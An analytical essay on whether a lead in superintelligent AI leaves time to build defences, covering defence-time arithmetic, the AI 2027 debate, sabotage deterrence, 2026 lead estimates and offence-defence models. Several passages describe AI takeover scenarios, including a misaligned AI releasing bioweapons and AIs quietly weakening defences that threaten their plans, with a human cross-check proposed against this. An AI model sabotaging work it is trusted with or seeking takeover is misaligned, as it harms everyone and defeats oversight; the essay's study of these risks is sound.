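*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of copies of an AI researcher design the next generation of AI without human help. Even if this sped up AI development only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. If research on defences sped up by the same amount, the leader could do five years of it in six months.

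Factories, trials and installation would not speed up tenfold. Let R be the months of research that a defence needs at normal speed, P the months needed to make, test and install it, and s the speed-up in research. Then

defence time = R/s + P

The table uses invented figures and a tenfold speed-up.

| Defence | Research at normal speed (R) | Everything else (P) | Defence time | Exposed after a six-month lead |
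|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure software for one company's servers | 40 months | 1 month | 5 months | not exposed |
| A vaccine against a new germ | 20 months | 10 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Air filters in most public buildings | 6 months | 60 months | about 61 months | about 55 months |
| A national missile defence | 60 months | 120 months | 126 months | 120 months |

Only the software is ready in time. The vaccine's total falls from 30 months to 12, which is still too late. The total for the filters barely changes because they need little research. If P is longer than the lead, no speed-up in research will be enough.

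Now suppose the leader has to spend the first three months making its own system safe. The software is then ready after eight months, two months too late. The AI could also help with the safety work, and at ten times normal speed it would do two and a half years of alignment research in those three months. But the leader would then be relying on the system's own work to decide whether to trust the system.

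AI-run factories and robots might shorten P. Halving P would reduce the time for the vaccine to seven months and for the missile defence to five and a half years.

Slow manufacturing also delays the attacker. A rival that gets superintelligent AI six months later still has to build its missiles or drones, so the leader probably has longer than six months to prepare for those. Software attacks could come almost at once, but many of the repairs could be made just as quickly. An engineered germ looks like the worst case in the table, because a small laboratory might make one quickly, while the vaccine and the filters would still have to reach everyone. Governments that want protection from germs should therefore put as much of it in place as they can before anybody has such an AI.

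### Buterin's argument that other people's defences improve too

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. In its darker ending, a misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030 by quietly spreading a dozen biological weapons through major cities and then setting them off.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI in that scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He pointed out that the same scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

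He roughly estimated that cleaner air might cut the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling people immediately that they are infected might cut it by a factor of 3, and strengthening the immune defences of the lungs and airways might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, and he put the likely range at 10 to 20. He thought this would stop even measles. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so an eighteenfold cut would just about stop it, but a tenfold cut would not.

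Buterin is also more hopeful about software security than most experts in the field. Once everybody has excellent bug-finding tools, he expects developers to find the dangerous flaws before they release a program. He admits that an attacker would do well in the short term if nobody else had such a tool. To resist persuasion by a superintelligent AI, people would need AI of their own that was loyal to them.

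Buterin says that successful defence depends on several conditions. The leading AI must not control the local bodies that run physical security, be able to hack everyone's defences at once, or dominate what people read and hear so thoroughly that nobody bothers to defend themselves. He concludes that defence is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". Aschenbrenner wants a long lead as a margin of safety, but Buterin thinks that one side's dominance may itself be a risk. He would slow down the most advanced AI, spread the technology more widely and install defences everywhere.

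Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed with much of this, including the danger of building up a single dominant AI. But he thought defenders probably couldn't overcome a six-month lead once AI was improving so fast. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the front and at least one of them had an aligned system. He doubted that any would, because he expected alignment work to set a company back by more than three months.

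Tom Davidson, who also studies rapid AI progress, replied that six months seemed fine. He argued that installing physical defences would take years, but so would building whatever an AI needed to take over. They disagree mainly about how much an attacker has to build. In the table's terms, Davidson is right about attacks that need drones and factories, but Kokotajlo has the stronger argument if a well-designed germ or a cyberattack would be enough.

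Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, replied that in the scenario the best AIs are all in one coalition and would be designing the defences themselves, so they could do a poor job on any defence that threatened their plans. Davidson suggested that the company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences, ask human experts for their own 50, and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo expected that some employees would become suspicious but would be unable to convince enough of their colleagues. Comparing the lists also works only for defences that human experts can think of.

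The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, has since moved some way towards Buterin's view. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### Sabotage before the lead counts

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that a leader would get to use its lead at all. A rival state has reason to fear a project close to superintelligence, because the leader could either lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and gain the power to dominate everyone. The rival will therefore prefer to sabotage the project. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

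A saboteur has several options short of war. Spies can read a company's internal messages, and insiders or hackers can spoil the training data or damage the model so subtly that the result looks like bad luck. If that fails, a state can openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally the building itself. The leader could bury its data centres, but this could cost several hundred billion dollars in total and would take three to five times as long as usual construction, so it could not finish in time with a lead of months.

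If sabotage sets a leader back by more than its lead, the saboteur moves ahead and the victim has a strong reason to retaliate. The authors expect fear of sabotage and retaliation to deter both sides and postpone superintelligence. That could give the world more time than any lead would. A stand-off of just over five years would be long enough even for the air filters in the table. But the stand-off would depend on data centres remaining vulnerable to sabotage, so the authors suggest formal understandings against fortifying them, similar to the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defences.

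A saboteur also has to know when to strike. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they cannot show how quickly the AI inside is improving. METR, an AI evaluation non-profit, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026 with the company's permission, and could estimate only that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Foreign spies would probably know less. A state relying on them could attack a harmless project by mistake or wait until it was too late, and an attack on a data centre could start the war that deterrence was meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend deterrence against its critics, but they too think it needs deliberate measures to keep it stable. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes inspections, clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, and data centres far from cities.

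### Yudkowsky's case for stopping everyone

Yudkowsky thinks no set of defences would be enough while rivals can still build superintelligent AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that two years after the leader is able to destroy the world, about five others will be able to as well, and that still weaker groups will follow as the technology gets cheaper. Any one of them could destroy the world by mistake. He therefore argued that a leader with an aligned system would have to use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, but he thought nobody was close to aligning a system powerful enough to do that. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares called for an international ban that would bind the leader too, with governments ready to use force to uphold it.

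He is equally sceptical that defenders will use their time. In a comment under Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin, he asked where he could find an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AI systems had encouraged, and why nobody had built one beforehand. He added that even Covid-19 had not led governments to shut down risky virus research, let alone invest heavily in defences.

These are fair examples of neglect, but other defences were built in time. IBM strengthened DES before anyone used it, and DNA companies repaired their screening before an attack was practical. In both cases a few firms could install the defence for everyone. Yudkowsky's complaint is much stronger for defences that millions of people have to adopt. He also gives too little weight to how hard it would be to achieve his own remedy, a worldwide ban, which needs the agreement of the same governments that he thinks will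 not invest in defence.

### Leads at the end of 2026

Nobody has built superintelligent AI yet, so the best available evidence of how long a lead might be is the gap between today's models. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 4 months since January 2026. In another comparison, it finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14.

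With a four-month lead, even the software defence in the table would be ready a month too late. A seven-month lead would be long enough, unless the leader spent three of those months on alignment.

Public models may understate the lead, because companies don't release their newest models immediately. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Chinese companies may also be holding models back.

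The American advantage in computing power is much larger than seven months might suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI does not expect China to close the gap this decade. Avi Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the overall American advantage at about nine to one. ServerNews reports that a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts it at about sixteen to one for training alone.

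Followers can make up for much of this by copying. They train on the outputs of American models, reuse methods that American companies have shown to work, and pick up ideas from blog posts and parties. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. Anthropic has argued that a lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible if the United States closes the loopholes in its chip controls and stops unauthorised copying, though Anthropic would also gain commercially from such measures. A 13-month lead would be just long enough for the vaccine in the table.

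Parrack expects computing power to matter more as AI takes over research, since more chips will mean more AI researchers and more experiments at once. If so, a leader with nine times the computing power could widen its lead when that lead mattered most. He also considers ways this could fail to happen, such as China pooling its chips when the United States could not, or export controls breaking down.

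### Whether research is already speeding up

On 5 November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. METR saw nothing likely to stop this progress in the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that forecast.

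The estimate has several weaknesses. The index of test results behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the details risked "handing out a road map for others to go faster". Such secrecy protects the lead but makes it harder for others to judge how much time is left.

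Anthropic's employees guessed that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and a twelvefold gain for individuals would not make the whole company twelve times as fast. According to a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, if half of the work isn't coding and goes no faster than before, even instant coding can only double output. The air filters come late in the table for the same reason.

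If only the leader speeds up, its lead could grow quickly. Suppose a rival is seven months behind and keeps to the old pace while the leader goes twice as fast. After a year, the rival would need another 19 months to reach where the leader was by then. If the rival can copy the leader or speed up as well, the gap might stay at about seven months.

A doubling is far from the tenfold speed-up in the example. If research on defences also went only twice as fast, the software would take 21 months and the vaccine 20, so neither would be ready within even a 14-month lead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that a simple extrapolation from METR's findings puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. A tenfold speed-up would then be more realistic, but there would be less time to prepare for it.

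### Stolen models

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can gain the results of years of work in an afternoon. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Stealing the weights may take more, but a state that expected to lose the race would have good reason to try.

The thief would still need chips to run the model. If the leader had nine times as many, it could run about nine copies for every one of the thief's, and so keep much of its advantage in research and in any war that depended on production. More chips would protect the leader less against attacks that need only a few copies, such as designing a germ or breaking into a power grid. The thief could also skip the alignment work, and would inherit any faults that the leader had not yet corrected.

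### What each position would have to show

Karnofsky, Aschenbrenner and Amodei would have to show that a leader can make its system safe and then produce and install the defences it needs before a rival catches up or steals the model. With leads as long as those of late 2026, that looks possible only for defences that are mostly software, or for physical ones that were largely installed beforehand. They would also have to say when the leader will stop and use its lead for this work. Amodei has invited outside evaluators into Anthropic to check its safety work, which would help others see whether the company had done so. METR found that Anthropic sped up in the same year, which makes such a check more necessary.

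Buterin's argument requires several capable AIs to stay close behind the leader, with at least one of them aligned and outside the leader's control. The small gaps between companies support his argument. He has much less evidence that people would install filters and sensors in time, and his conditions are not met if one AI can quietly gain control of everyone else's defences.

Sabotage can work as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect only if rivals can recognise a dangerous project early, damage it badly enough to matter and avoid a wider war. The project must also still be vulnerable when they act. A model that the leader has already copied to many data centres would be much harder to stop.

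Yudkowsky would have to show that a superintelligent AI could find an attack that got past every defence people could put up in time, including those designed with the help of other AIs. If he is right, a longer lead is useful mainly for arranging a ban, and the ban would still need a way to detect secret projects as the number of chips needed to build a dangerous AI falls.

Bostrom's comparison depends on how long AI would take to go from matching people at research to far surpassing them, which nobody has measured yet. METR measured a doubling over a year, which fits a transition of years better than one of weeks. But people still directed the process METR measured, and it might go much faster without them.

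## Whether attack is easier than defence in general

Much of the pessimism about nanotechnology and superintelligent AI rests on the more general belief that "it is easier to destroy than create", as Yudkowsky put it in 1997. If attack always beat defence, a first mover would rarely have time to protect itself, whatever the technology.

Attack is not necessarily easier than defence just because destroying something is easier than building it. A bomb can destroy in a second a building that took two years to put up, but the defender's task is to stop the bomb or make the bombing not worth the trouble, and how hard that is varies a great deal.

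### Openings and home ground

The best argument that attack is easier is that a defender has to cover every opening, because an attacker needs only one. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of a wall along a border. A wall along half of the border is worth much less than half as much as a complete one, because the attacker can go through the gap. France's Maginot Line of forts did not cover the Belgian border in 1940, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited this when it invaded. Hiding the target helps the attacker further. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies misled Germany about where they would land, so the German army had to spread its troops among many possible landing places.

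Defenders have advantages of their own. Troops behind cover are safer than troops advancing, and by an old rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point where they break through. Defenders can also share their work, as when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows once for everybody. And they can deter most thieves and governments by ensuring that an attacker would lose more than they gained, even if the attack could still succeed.

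Defenders also react to new threats. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* considers $10,000 worth of drones that could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy would buy any protection that cost less than the carriers are worth. As the potential loss grows, more kinds of protection become worth buying. This is a good argument about the long run, but it holds only if such protection exists and the navy has time to install it.

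Cheaper attacks also put less profitable targets at risk. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 post by a co-author of Epoch AI's study of Mythos Preview, points out that many weakly defended computers were safe only because skilled criminals had no time for them. As AI agents take over the work of breaking in, small victims become worth attacking. Low profits never deterred people who want destruction for its own sake.

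### What happens when both sides spend more

Strategists often express the offence-defence balance as a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is three to one. Garfinkel and Dafoe object that the ratio may change as both sides spend more. In their models, extra spending by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

One model describes an invasion. Suppose a border has ten points where an attacker could break through, and one unit of troops is the most that can usefully fight at any point. To break through, the attacker must outnumber the defender there by more than two to one. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so he spreads his troops evenly, while the attacker puts a full unit at each point he attacks. If each side has F units, and F is a whole number no greater than 5, the force that gets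 through is

F × (1 − F/5)

With one unit on each side, 0.8 of a unit gets through. This rises to 1.2 units with two or three on each side, then falls back to 0.8 with four. With five, nothing gets through, because the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the most the attacker can fit there, one unit.

Secret software flaws follow a similar pattern. If a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, the attacker is left on average with

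A × (N − D)/N

flaws that the defender has missed. With 100 flaws, and each side independently finding a share x of them, this becomes 100·x·(1 − x).

| Share each side finds (x) | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

When both sides get better at finding flaws in a system, the attacker benefits until each side finds half of them, and the defender benefits after that. But an attacker may need only one flaw to get in, in which case the defender has to find very nearly all of them. If a system has 100 flaws and each side independently has a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, the attacker still has a 63 per cent chance of knowing at least one that the defender missed.

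The two sides may also search at different speeds. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the model to organisations that are slow to adopt new defences. If attackers find 90 per cent of such an organisation's flaws and it finds only 10 per cent, then out of every 100 flaws, 81 are known only to the attackers. If defenders instead stay 40 percentage points ahead throughout, that number never exceeds 9, compared with a peak of 25 when both sides search at the same speed. A lead can therefore get defenders past the most dangerous stage, as long as they repair the flaws they find.

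### Slow repairs and new flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe make three simplifying assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, nobody adds new flaws, and finding flaws gets no harder until none are left. They count only secret flaws, so they stop counting a flaw as soon as the defender finds it, even if nobody has installed a repair.

That last simplification matters most in practice. Suppose users have repaired a share r of the flaws the defender has found. The attacker can then use 100·x·(1 − r·x) flaws. If r is one-half, better searching by both sides always helps the attacker, because the number of usable flaws rises from 9.5 when each side finds a tenth of the flaws to 50 when each finds them all.

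A steady supply of new flaws causes a similar problem. If each side can find 90 flaws, the attacker is left with 9 that the defender has missed when there are 100 in total, but 89 when there are 10,000. A program that its makers keep rewriting might stay in the top rows of the table. Garfinkel and Dafoe allow for this, and expect defence to win in the long run only if defenders can find most of the flaws faster than new ones appear.

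The defender benefits when both sides discover the same flaws. Attackers and defenders who search with the same AI model will probably find many of the same ones, although attackers can deliberately look where defenders have not. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that allowing for this overlap, or for flaws that get harder to find, did not change the basic pattern.

Before AI tools became good at finding software flaws, different groups seem to have rarely found the same ones. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile of secret flaws within a year. At that rate, there is a 25 per cent chance that somebody else would find a given flaw within five years, which is about as long as the NSA kept EternalBlue. Defenders were then near the top of the table, where more searching by both sides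 helps attackers.

They may have moved a long way down it since. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* estimates that Mythos Preview and earlier tools have found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe flaws in the code they examined. If attackers and defenders each found 75 per cent, and users had repaired everything the defenders found, attackers could still use about 19 flaws in every 100. If users had repaired only one in eight of the flaws the defenders found, roughly the share of Anthropic's open-source reports with a known patch in November, attackers could use 68. The post predicts that AI flaw-finding will eventually favour defence, after a rough 2026 and 2027. That seems right for programs whose makers and users act quickly, but too hopeful for devices that nobody can update.

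### Attacks that nobody can fully block

Extra spending favours the defender in the end only if the defender can cover every route well enough to stop whatever comes along it. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible against missiles. Each interceptor may miss, so if both sides double their numbers, twice as many missiles get through. A ship also could not fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover in place and fight several attackers in turn.

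The same condition applies to germs and replicators. Filters in every building would cover many of the routes by which an airborne germ spreads between people, but mirror bacteria would have far too many routes to cover. Replicators would still have a route if some countries refused Drexler's shield.

### Six centuries of war deaths

Tabarrok (2023) argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that even technological revolutions have seldom shifted the balance much. His main evidence is a graph of the share of people killed in war each year from 1400 to 2013. The share varies greatly from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to air strikes. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have not overwhelmed the internet. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable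 rise in biological attacks.

He suggests that the balance between attack and defence is stable because attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader has to hold the land he takes, and a hacker has to protect his own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore also makes every side more vulnerable.

Several readers objected that war deaths are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence. Ben Stewart pointed to castles, which favoured defenders until cannons could break them, and to machine guns, barbed wire and tanks. Strong defences can even increase deaths by prolonging wars, as in the First World War. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), by the political scientist James Fearon, disputes the conventional view that war is more likely when technology favours attack. NDU Press (2021) describes a balance that has shifted constantly because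 of social, economic and political change as well as technology.

Cullen O'Keefe argues in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024) that a brief advantage can be enough, which is the objection that matters most for a first mover's lead. Stronger societies have wiped out many others, and the conquerors' later need to defend themselves did not help the victims. A graph of six centuries would also barely show a two-year period of vulnerability in which nobody happened to attack.

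O'Keefe adds that the worst wars have become deadlier. The graph shows no wars before 1600 that killed more than 100 in every 100,000 of the world's people, but several in each century since. One reader replied that this may only show that more countries now fight at the same time. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 per cent of the population but hardly affected the world total.

Tabarrok's explanation also leaves out attackers who have nothing to defend. Wei Dai, another reader, gave the example of someone who wants to destroy the world with an engineered germ. The writer Gwern argued that the past is weak evidence about the worst nuclear weapons, because perhaps fewer than ten governments have ever been able to build them. A reader called finm pointed out that if defence includes a fixed delay, such as the time people take to respond, speeding up everything else favours attack.

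The historical record is a fair reason to distrust forecasts that a new technology will let one great power easily conquer another. It is much weaker evidence about what a small group could do with germs or replicators.

### How quickly rivals copy weapons

Even where attack is easier, the first mover has time to build defences if rivals are slow to copy the weapon. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the speed of copying depends on how much a weapon costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. According to a review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organisational change, so most countries preferred to counter them with submarines and anti-ship missiles. Nuclear weapons mainly require money, and less of it as knowledge spreads. For suicide bombing, the main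 obstacle is organisational, which Horowitz thinks is why older groups such as the Provisional IRA never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did.

A new weapon can also cancel the leader's earlier advantages. Britain's battleship *Dreadnought* made existing battleships obsolete, and Britain had the most of them. Germany had no large old fleet to replace, so it was able to narrow the gap.

Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying has become much harder since then. Germany built a ship comparable to the *Dreadnought*, but China has struggled to match American fighter jets despite extensive spying and access to foreign technology. Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, reports their explanation that much of the necessary skill is in the heads of thousands of workers rather than in the plans, and that a tiny error in an engine's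 cooling holes can be catastrophic. China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, but its most advanced ones were still exploding in ground tests.

The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) responds that governments sign treaties against the spread of weapons because technical difficulty is not enough to stop it. It also objects that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which countries can buy weapons they cannot build. Simple weapons also spread faster. In the 2019 interview, Mauro Gilli said the debate about drone warfare had almost completely faded, but cheap drones have since become central to the war in Ukraine.

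The first side to build a stealth fighter therefore probably has years before rivals catch up, because the aircraft is complex. It would have much less time with radar-jamming foil, a software exploit or an AI model that a thief can copy whole. Complexity also slows the leader's own defences, as it did with the American interceptors in Alaska.

### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers a weapon that almost anyone could copy. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

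In this imagined history, Szilard cannot keep the secret, because he has to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing. If the government bans nuclear physics, physicists will wonder about the reason and some will work it out. If it confiscates glass and batteries, people will hide some. Extortionists, and people who just want to see what happens, then destroy many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, civilisation survives, but without electricity or glass and under constant police surveillance.

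The example introduces his hypothesis that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone forbids, there is no dependable way to solve global problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

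If a weapon is hard to build, far fewer people may be both willing and able to use it. Suppose one person in ten million would use a particular bomb if they could build it. In a world of eight billion, that is 800 people. If only one person in a thousand could build it, and ability is unrelated to motive, the expected number who are both willing and able falls to 0.8.

Bostrom writes that a vulnerability closes when people can afford protection that keeps the damage acceptable, which may never happen. "Easy nukes" is an extreme case because the lead is very short and a defence may never be ready. The only useful preparation would be to prevent people from using the weapon, and Bostrom thinks the necessary surveillance would in some cases have to be running before the discovery.

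*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) sets out a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such ruinous technologies are extremely unlikely even if the world's governments stay as they are. Nielsen takes both hypotheses seriously and sees a range of positions between them. His most useful criticism, aimed at his own earlier view, is that the laws of physics do not settle the matter. Whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can already deal with it. If so, defences built beforehand can make the world less vulnerable without anyone watching every citizen.

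Nielsen questions the argument that easily caused disasters would already have happened by chance. Very few of the possible arrangements of matter have arisen by chance, while an engineer who understands the subject can search directly for a dangerous one. He imagines a planet with magnesium sand and a carbon dioxide atmosphere, where fire is almost unknown. Its inhabitants would have no reason to fear fire until they had learned enough chemistry to start one that burned everything.

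The hypothesis is also very hard to test, because it sets no date by which the dangerous invention must appear. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. "Easy nukes" shows convincingly that such an invention would be disastrous, but gives little idea of how likely one is. The likelihood matters because worldwide surveillance would itself be dangerous, for much the same reasons that the Foresight authors gave against leaving defence to a single dominant power.

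### Developing the defences first

Bostrom also supports a milder policy, *differential technological development*, of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. It can help even if people will eventually invent everything, because the order still matters. For example, he would avoid work on new ways to enrich uranium with lasers and put more effort into monitoring disease outbreaks. Buterin calls his version d/acc, for defensive acceleration, and emphasizes getting markets to support it more than Bostrom does.

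Nielsen thinks neither of them has solved the problem of who will pay for protection. Cleaning the air in a railway station mostly protects strangers, so private buyers will spend too little on such measures. He suggests taxing technologies, possibly including dangerous AI, for the harm they do to others, but admits that future harms are hard to price.

A more basic objection is that most technologies serve both attack and defence, though this applies to some much more than others. A model that finds software flaws helps whoever runs it, and research on a vaccine may show someone how to make a worse germ. A project helps if it shortens the defence time by more than it shortens the lead. Suppose, with invented figures, that some research brings a vaccine 12 months closer and the germ 4 months closer. It cuts the exposed period by 8 months, but would add 8 months if the figures were reversed.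 Work on air filters and masks gives an attacker almost no help, so governments can safely start there.

Even a purely defensive measure can make attack more tempting, as Nixon recognised about missile defences for cities. For example, a state that had secretly vaccinated its own people could release a germ with less fear of the consequences.

A policy that shifts the balance only part of the way towards defence might also leave rival states worse off than no shift at all. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they then spend heavily on arms and still fight large wars. When attack has a large advantage, wars are likely but shorter and less damaging. The model is a poor guide to terrorism or accidents,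 where a partial defence can save lives without setting off an arms race.

Finally, officials may back the wrong technologies. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that European powers before 1914 failed to see how strongly machine guns and barbed wire would favour defence, although both already existed. The effects of weapons that nobody has built are even harder to predict. This is a good reason to prefer defences that work against many threats, such as clean air and prompt software updates, over those designed for one.
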